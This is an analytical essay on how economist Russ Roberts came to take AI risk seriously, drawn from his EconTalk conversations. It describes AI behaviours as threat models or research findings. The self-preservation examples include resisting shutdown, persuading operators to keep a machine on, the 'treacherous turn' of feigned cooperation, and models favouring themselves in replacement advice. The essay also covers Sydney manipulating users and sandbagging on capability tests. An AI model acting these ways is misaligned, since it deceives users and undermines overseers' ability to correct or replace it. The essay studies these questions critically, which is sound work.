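# Russ Roberts's change of mind about the risk from artificial intelligence

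## Roberts's doubts before ChatGPT: the Hanson and Bostrom conversations

Russ Roberts is an American economist who hosts EconTalk, a weekly interview podcast published by the Library of Economics and Liberty, with an archive going back to 2006. In the 6 March 2023 episode, he introduced himself as belonging to Shalem College in Jerusalem and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. When he was a guest on Conversations with Tyler, for the episode *Russ Roberts on Life as an Economics Educator (Ep. 68)*, that show described him as someone who constantly revisits his own biases. He is also, by his own account, religious, and this had some bearing on his views about machines.

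Roberts doubted for years that artificial intelligence could threaten humanity. In March 2023 he told the neuroscientist Erik Hoel that he had been a sceptic but that Hoel had alarmed him. His much earlier conversations with the economist Robin Hanson, in January 2011, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in December 2014, give some idea of his initial views.

The worry is about superintelligence, a machine intelligence far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. People who fear it speak of existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Humanity surviving indefinitely with no say in its own future would count. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. This is harder than it may sound because the makers have to turn an intention into something a machine can act on, and a machine can satisfy the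 wording of an instruction without achieving its purpose.

### Robin Hanson and the robot economy, January 2011

Hanson talked with Roberts about a "singularity", by which he meant a sudden and drastic social change, caused by robots, that would include much faster economic growth. A blogger at Econlib (2011) recommended the 90-minute conversation on 3 January. In *Roberts On Robots*, Hanson (2011) noted that it was Roberts's longest podcast in over two years and took this as a sign of real interest. He also quoted Roberts as saying on the show, "This may all sound crazy but Robin makes it actually sound plausible."

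The plausibility presumably owed something to the economic history that opened the discussion. The physicist Steve Hsu liked that part best, and in *The Singularity and economic history* (Hsu 2011) he reproduced the figures from one of Hanson's papers. The population grew from about ten thousand human-like ancestors two million years ago to about four million humans ten thousand years ago, doubling every 225,000 years. Once people took up farming, their numbers doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times faster. Wealth per person hardly moved in those centuries because population soon caught up with any gain, so population is a rough measure of output. Over the last century world output has doubled about every fifteen years, roughly 60 times faster than under farming.

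If a third jump of similar size came, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Two earlier jumps are weak evidence that another will come, and the figures don't show what would cause it. Hanson suggested brain emulation, in which engineers would scan a human brain in fine detail, work out how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run the model on a large computer. The emulation would do whatever the original person could do, and its owners could copy it like any other file.

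Hsu agreed that this was the most plausible near-term route to AI. He pointed out that estimates of the computing power AI would need usually cover running a brain but leave out the vast search by which evolution produced one. Copying a finished brain avoids that search. He added that "most plausible" did not mean within fifty years. Engineers later built ChatGPT without scanning brains, by training networks on enormous amounts of text.

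Roberts had two main doubts. One was about what a brain is. Hanson holds that a brain is a large collection of cells that signal to each other, that it is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, and that scientists know well how those parts interact at close range. He concludes that a good enough model of the parts and their connections must reproduce the brain's overall behaviour, even if nobody can calculate that behaviour in advance. Roberts called this reductionist and asked whether everyone accepted it. "Being a religious person", he said, he could imagine something there that is not observable.

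Hanson was a little impatient with this. It reminded him of his disagreements with Tyler Cowen, another economist, who in Hanson's view trusted his own sense of what experts believe about hard science over Hanson's years of work in the area. But Hanson's forecast requires only that the model behave as the person would, whatever a mind is. If there is a soul and it has no effect on which words a person types or how well that person designs a bridge, an emulation without one would do the same work. Roberts's doubt counts against the forecast only if something unobservable changes what a person does, in which case some brain cells ought to fire in ways that their chemistry and their neighbours do not explain. That is a much stronger claim than Roberts made. He said only that he could imagine more than the physical.

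His other doubt came from economics. Hanson argued that when producers can make much more of a good at about the same cost, and that cost drops fast, the price usually drops too. He said robot labour would be such a good, so wages would fall for any task that robots could do. Hanson thought Roberts would accept this argument for computer memory but resist it for wages, because Roberts does not believe that plentiful cheap immigrant labour lowers wages. So he offered an extreme case in which trillions of people are waiting just offshore, all willing to work for a dollar an hour. If a country let in as many as wanted to come, he argued, wages would surely fall to a dollar an hour.

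Roberts replied that nobody can simply declare that wages will fall, because some kinds of labour are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other worth more. Cheap bricklaying robots would hurt bricklayers, but they would also make buildings cheaper, so people would order more of them and architects might earn more. Roberts spoke of such "complicated secondary effects". Hanson granted that they exist but still thought wages would probably fall overall.

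A reader of Hanson's post took something like Roberts's side, citing history. Machines replaced human muscle around 1900 and computers took over clerical work in the 1980s, and wages didn't seem to drop much in either case. The reader also expected voters to change the laws about ownership if robots became that productive and their owners kept all the gains.

The historical evidence is good but limited, because each of those machines took over a limited range of tasks and displaced workers could move to the rest. Hanson was describing a machine that can do any mental work a person can. An employer who can rent an emulated architect for a dollar an hour will not pay a human architect fifty. Complementary labour can keep wages up in general only if there is valuable work that people can do and emulations cannot. Roberts's two doubts are therefore more closely connected than Hanson's account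 suggests. If the brain is only its parts, it is hard to say what such work would be, apart from jobs where customers insist on a human being, but if the brain is something more, there might be plenty of it. Hanson thought the wage question was the easier one to settle, as a plain application of standard theory, and invited other economists to weigh in. It seems to me harder to settle than that, because the answer depends on how completely an emulation copies the brain.

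### Nick Bostrom and superintelligence, December 2014

Hanson's robots might impoverish workers, but neither of the doubts Roberts reported concerned machines turning on people. That became the subject on 1 December 2014, when Roberts interviewed Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and had just published *Superintelligence*. Reviewing the book for the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) found it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than anything before it on the long-term risks of AI, a topic mostly confined until then to conference papers, edited volumes and journalists' books. According to the programme notes for EconTalk's *Nick Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), Roberts and Bostrom spent a little over an hour discussing how likely the worst scenarios were, how to reduce the risk, and what would become of labour markets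 and human flourishing.

Bostrom's argument in the book begins with capability. If engineers build a machine that is good at designing machines, it can improve itself, and the improved version is better at making the next improvement. Bostrom left open how long it would take to get from roughly human ability to something far beyond it, and considered everything from minutes to decades.

The machine will also have a goal, in the sense that it chooses actions by how well they serve some objective. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. His best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Greater intelligence would make it better at getting paperclips made, but would not lead it to conclude that paperclips are a poor thing to fill the world with, because that conclusion would not increase the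 number of paperclips.

From there Bostrom gets to instrumental goals, aims that help with almost any other aim. A switched-off machine makes no paperclips, so staying on is useful to it. Keeping its objective unchanged is useful too, since a later version with a different objective would make fewer. More computing power, better technology and more raw materials also help. No programmer has to write these aims into the machine, and they would be much the same if it were trying to cure a disease or prove theorems. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made a similar argument in a 2008 conference paper.

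If all this is true, people would lose control of the machine. They can switch it off or rewrite its objective, and they are using land, energy and matter that it could use for other purposes. A machine that understood this would also have reason to behave well while it was weak, so that people had no reason to step in. Its makers would test it during those years and find it helpful. Once it was strong enough, it would stop cooperating, which Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn".

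Many people's first objection is that a machine has no feelings or wants, so it would have no reason to do any of this. Roberts put this desires objection to Hoel in 2023 in the voice of an imagined sceptic, who says that a system may be able to pass an exam but is not sentient and is "not going to have desires". Since he was playing a part, the line is weak evidence of what he himself believed, then or in 2014. The objection resembles his question to Hanson about whether a brain is only its physical parts, because both depend on a difference between having a mind and merely working like one.

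Bostrom's argument does not depend on that difference. According to the summary in *Dangers of A.I. with Guest Nick Bostrom* (2015), from another podcast, listeners should put aside whether the machine could be conscious or have a soul, because it needs neither to design and build a trillion tiny robots and remake the earth with them. Similarly, a chess program feels no fear, but it defends its king because losing the king scores badly. An opponent who expected it to neglect its king because it feels no fear would lose.

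This is a good reply to the objection as people usually put it, but nobody has seen a chess program resist being switched off. The off switch is not part of the game, and the program has no objective beyond the end of the game. Bostrom's instrumental goals arise in a machine that pursues something in the outside world over a long time and represents itself as part of that world. A sceptic could therefore concede the point about feelings and ask whether engineers will build such machines. That seems a better question than whether the machine would want anything, and one can investigate it.

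Roberts told Hoel that he "used to say" people could just unplug an AI that got out of control, but he didn't say when he had held that view. In his book, Bostrom distinguishes between limiting what a machine can do and shaping what it tries to do. Unplugging is a limit, and he regards limits as a stopgap at best. While the machine is weak or well behaved, nobody has a reason to unplug it. By the time somebody does, it may have copied itself elsewhere or persuaded the person at the switch to leave it on. Persuasion was the danger Roberts recalled when he summed up the 2014 interview for EconTalk listeners more than eight years later. He said Bostrom had argued that AI could become smart enough to trick people into doing its bidding, because it would understand them so well.

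Whether intelligence brings that kind of power is perhaps the most contestable part of the case. The cleverest people do not run the world, and knowing how to persuade someone is not the same as having armies and factories. Bostrom answers that differences among humans are the wrong comparison. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide, because of a fairly modest difference in brains. One can object that no single human brain achieved this, and that it took many people trading and passing on what they had learned over thousands of years. Hanson had pressed a version of this objection in 2008, in a long written debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson expected machine intelligence to speed up the whole economy and doubted that one system would get far ahead of everybody else. Roberts's two guests both foresaw enormous change from thinking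 machines, but they disagreed about whether a single machine could take over.

The interview did not persuade Roberts, but he wrote what he later called a lengthy follow-up to it. In 2023 he was still directing listeners to both.

Two weeks after interviewing Bostrom, on 15 December 2014, Roberts interviewed Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University whom he would later name to Hoel as a fellow sceptic. According to the notes to EconTalk's *Gary Marcus on the Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (2014), Marcus argued that truly transformative machines were still a long way off because the exponential gains so far had been in hardware, not software. He also criticised "big data" for its reliance on correlations. But he was more sceptical about the timetable than about the danger. He worried that advances in AI could harm human flourishing, and he proposed stricter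 programming standards to keep mistakes from becoming catastrophic if advanced AI did arrive. A listener who accepted his view had reason not to be frightened in 2014, but only while the software remained poor.

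## The 2023 conversation with Erik Hoel that alarmed Roberts

By early 2023 the software had improved a great deal. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November, and in February Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot to testers. Both ran on large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text. On 6 March Roberts interviewed Hoel about them for EconTalk, which released the episode, *Erik Hoel on the Threat to Humanity from AI* (2023), on 3 April. Hoel had written his doctorate on the neuroscience of consciousness and had last been on the show in September 2022 to talk about effective altruism.

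Roberts began the EconTalk conversation by congratulating Hoel on being the first person to alarm him about AI's potential threat to humanity. He contrasted Hoel with Kevin Kelly, a recent guest who was not scared at all. He said his alarm was more like "a bad feeling in the pit of my stomach" than a thought that he may have underestimated the threat. He gave no probability of disaster, before or after.

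Roberts's alarm came from an essay, *I am Bing, and I am evil*, which Hoel had published the month before in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. Roberts called it a screed and a rant, and Hoel more or less agreed. Hoel argues that humanity has faced two threats to the whole species, nuclear weapons and climate change, and has handled both badly but well enough to survive. He considers artificial general intelligence, a machine that can reason across subjects as a person can, to be the third. He wanted people to panic about it because he thinks they never deal with a threat of that size until they get worked up.

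Hoel told Roberts that the older arguments from Bostrom and others can be too specific, so that listeners start quibbling over whether a machine would really turn everyone into paperclips. He based his own case on what Microsoft had just released.

### Sydney

Sydney was Microsoft's internal name for the Bing chatbot. During a long chat with Kevin Roose, a reporter for the *New York Times*, it told him this name as a secret, declared its love for him, and said that he didn't love his wife and should leave her. It ordered another user to agree that the time was 11:56:32 GMT and to obey it as a master.

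In his second essay, *Navigating the AI Apocalypse as a Sane Person* (2023), which RealClearBooks carried, Hoel wrote that Sydney went after the reporter's marriage "without any prompting". He was more careful with Roberts, saying that the reporter knew how good the material was and perhaps encouraged it, although Sydney started much of it. Hoel also said that long chats went wrong because the model predicts its next words from the whole conversation so far, so any strange exchanges influence what follows. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations and how much the chatbot could talk about itself.

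Roberts thought the exchange read like the transcript of a psychotic person, and he wondered whether it was a hoax, with the reporter writing Sydney's lines. Hoel had worried about the screenshots he found on Reddit, and he admits in his essay that he could not verify them. But Microsoft's reaction would be odd if the exchange were a hoax. Dorf on Law's *Open the Pod Bay Doors, Hal* (2023) quotes the company's chief technology officer telling Roose that he was glad the conversation was happening in the open. The Associated Press also had a hostile exchange with Bing. According to Hot Air's *Bing's chatbot is really scary* (2023), the chatbot compared the agency's reporter to Hitler and claimed to have evidence linking the reporter to a murder in the 1990s.

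Roberts pointed out that the suspicion was a compliment to the machine. In a Turing test, a judge reads written answers and tries to tell whether a person or a computer produced them, and here an experienced reader couldn't be sure. Roberts also expected people to attribute their own writing to the machine. He had seen someone on Twitter post a poem on a controversial subject and credit it to ChatGPT, and he thought the person had clearly written it and didn't want to admit it.

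Roberts asked about a worse case, in which Microsoft's engineers put the polite "butler mask" (Hoel's phrase) back on Sydney and it takes the mask off again. Hoel said these models could not do that because they were too easily distracted to form a plan and keep to it, which made them unthreatening for now.

### The campfire

A story about prehistory in Hoel's essay alarmed Roberts. Hoel writes that nine human species were alive 300,000 years ago and that only ours is left, probably because our ancestors killed or outcompeted the others. He imagines Neanderthals welcoming *Homo sapiens* into their camp with food and a place by the fire, and looking forward to the advances in hunting that the guests will bring. Roberts said this made the hair on the back of his neck stand up. It also opened him to the possibility that the "more analytical arguments" carried some weight.

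In Roberts's retelling, the Neanderthals reason that the newcomer has better tools and could make them more productive. They may have been right that the newcomer would improve their hunting. Roberts had made a similar argument to Hanson in 2011, that cheap robot bricklayers might raise the earnings of architects. He has often pointed to the gains from working with a more capable partner, so he might well find the story uncomfortable, though he did not draw the connection himself.

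The story is weaker as an argument. *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals competed because both were animals that needed food, territory and mates. A machine has no such needs unless its construction or its task supplies them. The story therefore assumes an answer to the objection about desires that Roberts raised later in the interview.

### Autocomplete, and a machine told to move a box

Before raising it, Roberts explained to listeners how he thought ChatGPT worked. If someone asked for a poem about love in the style of Dr. Seuss, the program might begin "love is a", then search millions of sentences for words that have followed that phrase, sometimes choosing the most common and sometimes a surprising one. He thought of ChatGPT as a slightly smarter version of Gmail's suggested replies.

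Hoel accepted this as a metaphor but said there is no look-up table. Such a table would not work, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10<sup>47</sup> strings of ten words, so nearly every long passage would be missing from it. Engineers instead show the network part of a text, such as half a Reddit comment, and have it produce the rest. They compare its output with the real continuation, use the chain rule from calculus to work out how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjust the connections slightly. They repeat this an enormous number of times.

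To show how odd this is as a way of teaching, Hoel imagined alien neuroscientists who want a child to learn mathematics. The child takes a test and gets half the questions right. The aliens have watched every neuron, so they rewire the child's brain until all the answers come out right, without explaining anything. The child then scores 80 per cent on a test of unseen questions. The child has learned something general, but the aliens can't say what it is.

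The correction matters because a look-up table holds only what somebody put into it, while a trained network may have picked up abilities that nobody chose. Hoel's example was that a network needs a good understanding of human motives to continue a story well. Roberts accepted that a network may have unknown abilities. He noted that teachers don't really know how twelve years of schooling produce a mathematician, and that Beethoven too, in a sense, only had to know which note came next. But he would not conclude from this that the program was a brain. Understanding a character's motives is also different from having motives, so Hoel's example did not answer the sceptic's objection that a machine is "not going to have desires", which Hoel put off to talk about training.

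When Hoel came back to the question, he answered with the argument from instrumental goals that Bostrom had made with paperclips, which Hoel traced back to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky. In Hoel's version, a much later Sydney, more intelligent than any person, has the job of carrying a box across a room. Like the paperclip machine, it has a reason to stay on. It also has a reason to get away from its user, because the user could give it a different task and the box would then stay where it is.

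The box is easier to picture than a world of paperclips, but it is a poor case for the conclusion. Moving a box takes a minute, so the surest way for the machine to avoid interruption is to move it right away. Running away from the user first would take longer and add new ways to fail. The argument works only if the machine treats even a tiny increase in its chance of success as worth any amount of trouble, or if its task goes on for a long time. Hoel assumed the first condition when he described the machine as "hell bent" on its goal "because I'm an AI". A long task, such as running a company or a research programme, would have been a better example. Hoel also said that Sydney had no goals beyond the ones its prompts gave it.

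Roberts was not fully persuaded. A few minutes after the box came up, he said that in his "saner moments" he could step back and see only a primitive autocomplete program. On this view, the transcript felt creepy because he was reading human intent into it. He had heard such words from people, and a person who says them is usually dangerous, but Sydney was not hoping that the reporter would leave his wife. Roberts said that a robot might comfort him in the same way when he was sad, though he would know that it didn't care about him.

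Hoel agreed that people will read too much into these systems. He doubted that language models are conscious, though he said that science has no settled way to find out. But he argued that a system that acts intelligently is intelligent, and that the intelligence is the dangerous part. A town on a film set is fake because no one can spend a night in its hotel, but a system that really answers exam questions isn't missing anything comparable. He added that a world of unconscious machines might be the worst outcome, since nobody would be left to experience anything.

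Passing an exam shows only ability, though, and to be a threat an AI must also use that ability to pursue a goal over time. Hoel had just said that Sydney was bad at that. Roberts's calmer view therefore described the current chatbot fairly, but was much less useful as a forecast of its successors. He seems to have sensed this, because soon afterwards he called the moment a watershed in human existence and said he wasn't sure that this was too dramatic.

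### Was Sydney evidence of danger?

How far Sydney's behaviour should move anyone depends on what it is supposed to show. In odds form, Bayes's rule reads

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the transcript if the claim is true ÷ chance of the transcript if it is false).

Sydney's lines are weak evidence that it had formed aims of its own. A network trained on a vast amount of human writing, which includes many jealous lovers and rebellious robots, was about as likely to produce them without such aims as with them, so they hardly change the odds. They are much stronger evidence that a large company would release a system whose behaviour it could neither predict nor explain, because a company with firm control of its product would have been very unlikely to let it say such things to a reporter.

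Holden Karnofsky, in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, came to a similar view at the time. His best guess was that Bing was acting out a kind of story it had seen before, which he noted could still be dangerous. He saw no sign of a global catastrophe in Bing's behavior, but it disturbed him that nobody could clearly explain it. He also expected Microsoft to make the chatbot less weird and warned that this might falsely reassure people.

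Sydney gave Roberts little reason to think that a machine wanted anything, but together with the campfire it led him to reconsider arguments about AI risk that had not persuaded him in 2014. It also drew his attention to who was in charge, and he told Hoel that it was "a little weird" to trust profit-maximising companies, which care about novelty and money, not to do anything terrible.

Researchers have since gathered more direct evidence about goals. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models advised on whether to replace one AI system with another, across 1,000 generated scenarios. Each model advised once as the system in place and once as the candidate to replace it. Most of the instruction-tuned models reversed their advice in their own favour more than 40 per cent of the time. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*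 (Højmark and Newman, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports a subtler behaviour. During ordinary tests, the language model GLM-5.3 sometimes reasoned, unprompted, that its present actions might shape later models through training, and it took this into account in deciding what to do. It seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended, but a model with bad goals could reason in the same way. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, gives the same answer to the sceptic as Hoel: self-preserving behaviour comes from the pursuit of goals by systems that have tools and some awareness of their situation, and not from a survival instinct. But Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025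 and rated the evidence for self-preservation only "weakly plausible", largely because the tests were artificial. Their rating describes the strength of the evidence, not the likelihood of the danger. A sceptic can still say that such models feel nothing, but can no longer be confident that the models will behave as if they had no goals.

### Ruin, God and regulation

Near the end Roberts asked Hoel to play ChatGPT and answer as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, might. Hoel guessed that Altman would want to build the technology before someone more reckless did and would think that benefits such as curing cancer outweigh the risk. He compared this with the reasoning of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed a few months earlier.

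Roberts's reply is the clearest statement of his position in the episode. He said that he and Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk, understand that expected value is a bad guide to how to live. Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Taleb's point, as Roberts put it, is that you have to stay in the game, so the goal is to avoid ruin, which here would be human extinction.

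The difference shows up in a bet that doubles your money nine times out of ten and otherwise takes all of it. Each round multiplies your expected wealth by 1.8, so after twenty rounds the average is about 127,000 times what you began with. But only about 12 per cent of players (0.9<sup>20</sup>) win all twenty rounds. The average is high because of their winnings, and the other 88 per cent have nothing.

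The argument suited someone in Roberts's position because it let him take the danger seriously without first deciding how likely it was. But it sets no threshold below which a chance of ruin can be ignored. If even the smallest chance counts, the rule could also forbid going without AI, since people might need it to survive some future plague. People who reason by expected value can also reach Roberts's conclusion by counting extinction as the loss of the entire human future, so they and Roberts may disagree less about extinction than he implied.

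Roberts then brought up God, noting that it was the first time in the conversation. Some people see no great loss if machines replace humanity, since the machines learned from human words, music and art and would be the next stage of us. Roberts said that he takes the idea of God seriously, and that a believer thinks human beings have a special role in the world. On that view, being supplanted by something "better" is not a goal. In 2011 his religion had made him doubt Hanson's claim that a brain is only its physical parts. In 2023 it gave him a reason to mind if a machine took over. That reason is compatible with his earlier doubt but has a very different effect on how one feels about AI, and it doesn't bear on how likely a takeover is.

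Roberts was much less sure what anyone should do. He joked about inviting the thousand best AI researchers to a conference, locking the doors and sending them off in a spaceship, then admitted he was drawn to the view that nobody can stop this work, because people strive to understand things. Hoel thought the field was controllable because so few companies could afford it. He cited George Orwell, who wrote in 1945 that the atomic bomb would have very different effects if it were as cheap as an alarm clock than if it cost as much as a battleship. The comparison fails once a network has been trained, because the network is then a file that can be copied. Hoel had mentioned a model that Facebook lent to researchers, one of whom apparently put it on the internet forum 4chan.

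Hoel proposed a broad test of mental ability and an agreement among companies not to build any system that beat every human on every part of it. Roberts teased him for being naive, because a company could train its system to do badly on the test. Safety researchers now worry that a model might do badly on purpose without its makers training it to. Uuk and colleagues use the standard term "sandbagging" for deliberate underperformance on tests of what a model can do.

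Roberts then gave three ways of restraining AI. The government could limit the size of companies, which he found repugnant but might consider if the human race were at stake. It could regulate AI as it regulates other dangerous products, with bans and fines for anything toxic. Or the researchers could restrain themselves. This last idea appealed to him most, but he said it would never happen. He said you would expect people who believed their work might destroy humanity to consider doing something else, but people have always gone looking for poisons. He saw an interesting parallel in the apparent limit on the size of nuclear weapons, but did not know how anyone would enforce such a limit on AI.

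Roberts took the danger seriously, but he didn't trust the government to deal with it either. When Hoel compared AI to climate change, Roberts warned that some people think an existential threat justifies everything, and that others want to take control. Later he said that the political system is not good at responding thoughtfully to such threats and would probably get worse at it as people found it harder to tell humans from machines.

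EconTalk sometimes follows an episode with an Extra, a short post for listeners. A blogger at Economist Writing Every Day wrote the Extra for this episode, "Who's Afraid of Artificial Intelligence?", and announced it in *EconTalk Extra on Erik Hoel*. The Extra discusses Hoel's closing comparison. He had found an injured rabbit outside his door and called an animal rescue service, then went inside and ate a pizza with pork on it. He said people may like the wildlife next door, but they will build a parking lot over it and the animals will never know why. The blogger asks whether AI might come to treat people as people treat wild deer, without malice and without much regard for any one of them. That prospect is milder than the campfire, since there are still plenty of deer, but deer have no say in where people build.

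## How Roberts questioned the pessimists: Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz

Hoel left Roberts uneasy but without a settled opinion about how likely disaster was. Over the next few months, Roberts interviewed two people who had one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hanson's opponent in the 2008 debate, believes that AI smarter than people will kill everyone. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, expects things to end badly unless people take serious action.

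### Yudkowsky and the burden of proof

Yudkowsky had been writing about the danger for about twenty years. At the end of March 2023, he proposed in *Time* that governments impose an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and be willing to bomb any data centre that broke it. Roberts had told Hoel that he found even limits on the size of companies repugnant, so he would have needed a lot of persuading to accept Yudkowsky's proposal.

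EconTalk released the 78-minute interview, *Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Dangers of AI*, on 8 May 2023. The show advertised it as an explanation of why "we should be very, very afraid", but that is Yudkowsky's view, and Roberts doesn't seem to have shared it after the interview.

In a forum thread, *Culture War Roundup for the week of May 8, 2023* (2023), a listener who mostly agrees with Yudkowsky called the interview a "train wreck". The listener says Roberts began with an easy question, roughly why Yudkowsky thinks AIs will kill all of humanity. Yudkowsky responded by asking Roberts to explain why they won't, so that he could pick the explanation apart. By this account, Roberts had no strong arguments, the same thing happened a couple more times, and Roberts still wasn't convinced at the end. This is an irritated listener's paraphrase, but someone who mostly agrees with Yudkowsky had little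 reason to understate how well he did.

Yudkowsky had tried something similar on another economist, Bryan Caplan, in 2016. He listed the steps of his argument and asked which ones Caplan denied. Caplan (2016) replied point by point. The first step, the orthogonality thesis that Bostrom also relies on, combines several claims, including that AIs are not automatically nice and that moral internalism is false. Moral internalism is the view that anyone who really sees that an act is wrong has some motive not to do it. If it were true, a machine clever enough to work out ethics would have some motive to act ethically.

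Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice. He found the other claims too full of jargon to judge and wrongly assumed that they all meant roughly the same thing. Careless engineers could build a nasty machine even if a really intelligent one would realize that its goal was stupid, so Caplan may have agreed to less than Yudkowsky needed. Caplan also had the list in front of him and could take his time, while Roberts had to answer aloud.

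Yudkowsky argues this way because he thinks disaster is the default, since most of the goals a very powerful machine might have leave no room for people. He therefore wants anyone who expects to survive to say what will prevent it. But Roberts was asking about the default itself, and being unable to say what will prevent a disaster does not show that it will happen.

Yudkowsky may also have been arguing for more than he needed. Roberts's rule was to avoid ruin, so a real chance of disaster was reason enough for caution. Near-certainty is much harder to establish and would have added little, although it matters a great deal to whether one should bomb data centres. Yudkowsky has not moderated his claim of near-certainty since. In *Can We Survive AI?*, Harris (2025) interviewed him and Nate Soares about their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

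### How a text predictor could come to want something

That spring, Roberts mainly struggled to see how a program that predicts text could come to want anything. According to *Foyle's Shortform*, Yudkowsky said in a later podcast interview that some people get stuck on the idea of a machine with motivations of its own.

Yudkowsky had published part of an answer in April 2023, in an essay on how much ability prediction requires. He supposed that somewhere on the internet there is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. Whoever wrote the line "8,633, 89, 97" only had to multiply, but a program that has read "8,633" and must predict the rest has to find the factors. That is much harder, and no known method can do it on an ordinary computer when the primes are very large. Yudkowsky didn't expect a language model to manage that either. He argued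 that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it, so a program trained on human writing need not stop at human ability.

That answers anyone who thinks autocomplete must stay stupid, but a program could factor enormous numbers without wanting anything. To explain how a program could come to want things, Yudkowsky has long compared training to evolution. Natural selection favoured our ancestors only for leaving copies of their genes, which they knew nothing about. They came to want food, sex and the company of friends because creatures that wanted those things left more descendants. Many of those descendants now use contraception. Engineers who select a network for one result may likewise end up with a system that pursues something else that coincided with that result during training.

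The comparison with evolution is weak close to the point where Roberts was stuck. Evolution worked on animals that lived or died by what they did. A network learning to predict the second half of a Reddit comment can't change the comment, so it gains nothing by planning to bring about some state of the world. It might learn to describe people who have aims without acquiring any itself. Roberts's doubt was therefore reasonable for a pure text predictor. But developers now also train models on whether they complete long tasks, such as repairing a large program, and a system that keeps working towards a result scores higher on those. The comparison fits this kind of training much better.

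Yudkowsky made an easier argument later in 2023 on another podcast, hosted by Coleman Hughes. Hughes asked why AI was going to destroy us when ChatGPT seemed pretty nice. Yudkowsky started from the fact that AI's makers don't understand what they build, according to the transcript posted by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was also a guest. That argument might have worked better with Roberts, who had already accepted Hoel's point that a network may have abilities nobody chose.

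### What listeners made of it

One admirer thought the EconTalk interview was among Yudkowsky's better recent ones, but conceded that the show's usual audience gave it a mixed reception at best. This admirer had read Yudkowsky's long series of essays on his way of thinking and supposed that many of the commenters had not. Some commenters who said they had read the essays still rejected his arguments. The disappointed listener in *Culture War Roundup for the week of May 8, 2023* wanted Yudkowsky to prepare a five-minute version free of jargon and test it on people who had never heard of him. This listener thought Yudkowsky had done much better with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who knew more about the subject and asked better questions.

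Some commenters in that thread wanted more than a clearer presentation. One thought that Yudkowsky could give a tight argument but left out the necessary specifics and made everyone else prove him wrong. Another compared him unfavourably with scientists who want money for asteroid surveys. Those scientists can look for particular collisions and run small experiments on deflecting an asteroid.

The asteroid comparison is good, but it doesn't show that the danger from AI is small. Astronomers can use craters to estimate how often asteroids hit. No civilisation is known to have lost control to its machines, but if this can happen only once, the lack of earlier cases doesn't offer much reassurance. The demand for small experiments is fairer. Researchers can't stage a takeover, but they have since begun to test whether a model argues against its own replacement.

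One commenter said he cherished Roberts and his show but had skipped the episode because he was tired of "AI doomerism" and wanted to hear about "the cool and awesome future" instead. Roberts might have sympathised with the tiredness, since he told Mowshowitz on 27 June that he meant each of his episodes on AI to be the last for a while.

### Mowshowitz and the dial of progress

EconTalk's *Zvi Mowshowitz on AI and the Dial of Progress* came out on 7 August 2023 and runs for 97 minutes. Mowshowitz writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, which covers AI almost weekly. He wanted to know why so many intelligent people think AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, and why they argue about extinction so badly. The investor Marc Andreessen had just published a long essay arguing the optimistic view.

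Mowshowitz's explanation is that people behave as if society had a single dial for progress, which it can only turn up or down. They therefore treat a position on any new technology as a position on progress in general. Someone who believes that fear and paperwork have already held back housing, nuclear power and new medicines will see a proposal to slow AI as another attempt to turn the dial down. That person will give little thought to whether AI might kill people, and will accept almost any argument against slowing it. People who dislike technology companies do the same in reverse.

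Mowshowitz wants faster progress in nearly every area, including more houses, more nuclear reactors and medicines that reach patients sooner. He makes an exception for the most powerful AI systems because he thinks they could end the human race.

People who think there is only one dial are not necessarily foolish. If restrictions on AI spread to everything else, one would have to weigh the danger from AI against the loss of progress in general, and not just against what AI itself could offer. But governments have sometimes restricted one technology without stopping progress elsewhere. Most of them agreed in the 1970s to give up biological weapons, and biology and medicine kept advancing. The example is less encouraging about enforcement, because the Soviet Union signed the agreement and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. The theory is about why people say what they say, so even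 if Andreessen is treating AI as a vote on progress, he could still be right about AI.

Roberts usually favours markets and innovation, so the theory would predict that he would dismiss the danger, but he had not. He was reluctantly open to limits on company size, which was the kind of exception Mowshowitz was asking people to make. But his distrust of what people do in the name of an emergency resembles the worry behind the single dial, and it's a reasonable worry about a government that is about to gain new powers over computing. Roberts seems to have held both views at once, which left him without much of a policy but also meant that he had not settled the question by his general liking for innovation.

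### What "smart" means

Roberts told Mowshowitz that he was somewhere between the heavy users of chatbots and the people who have never tried them. He asked what it means to call such a system smart, a question that enthusiasts and pessimists both tend to skip. A language model can supply more information than any person, but so can a search engine, which people don't fear.

The question matters because much of the case for alarm depends on what "smarter than people" means. Yudkowsky and Bostrom mean something closer to skill at finding actions that bring about a result, including in unfamiliar situations. Machines had surpassed people in knowledge years earlier without causing human extinction, but a machine can have knowledge without this skill, or the skill without much knowledge. A search engine can find books about chess but can't play a game. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind presented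 in 2017, started with only the rules, practised against itself and soon beat the strongest chess program of the day.

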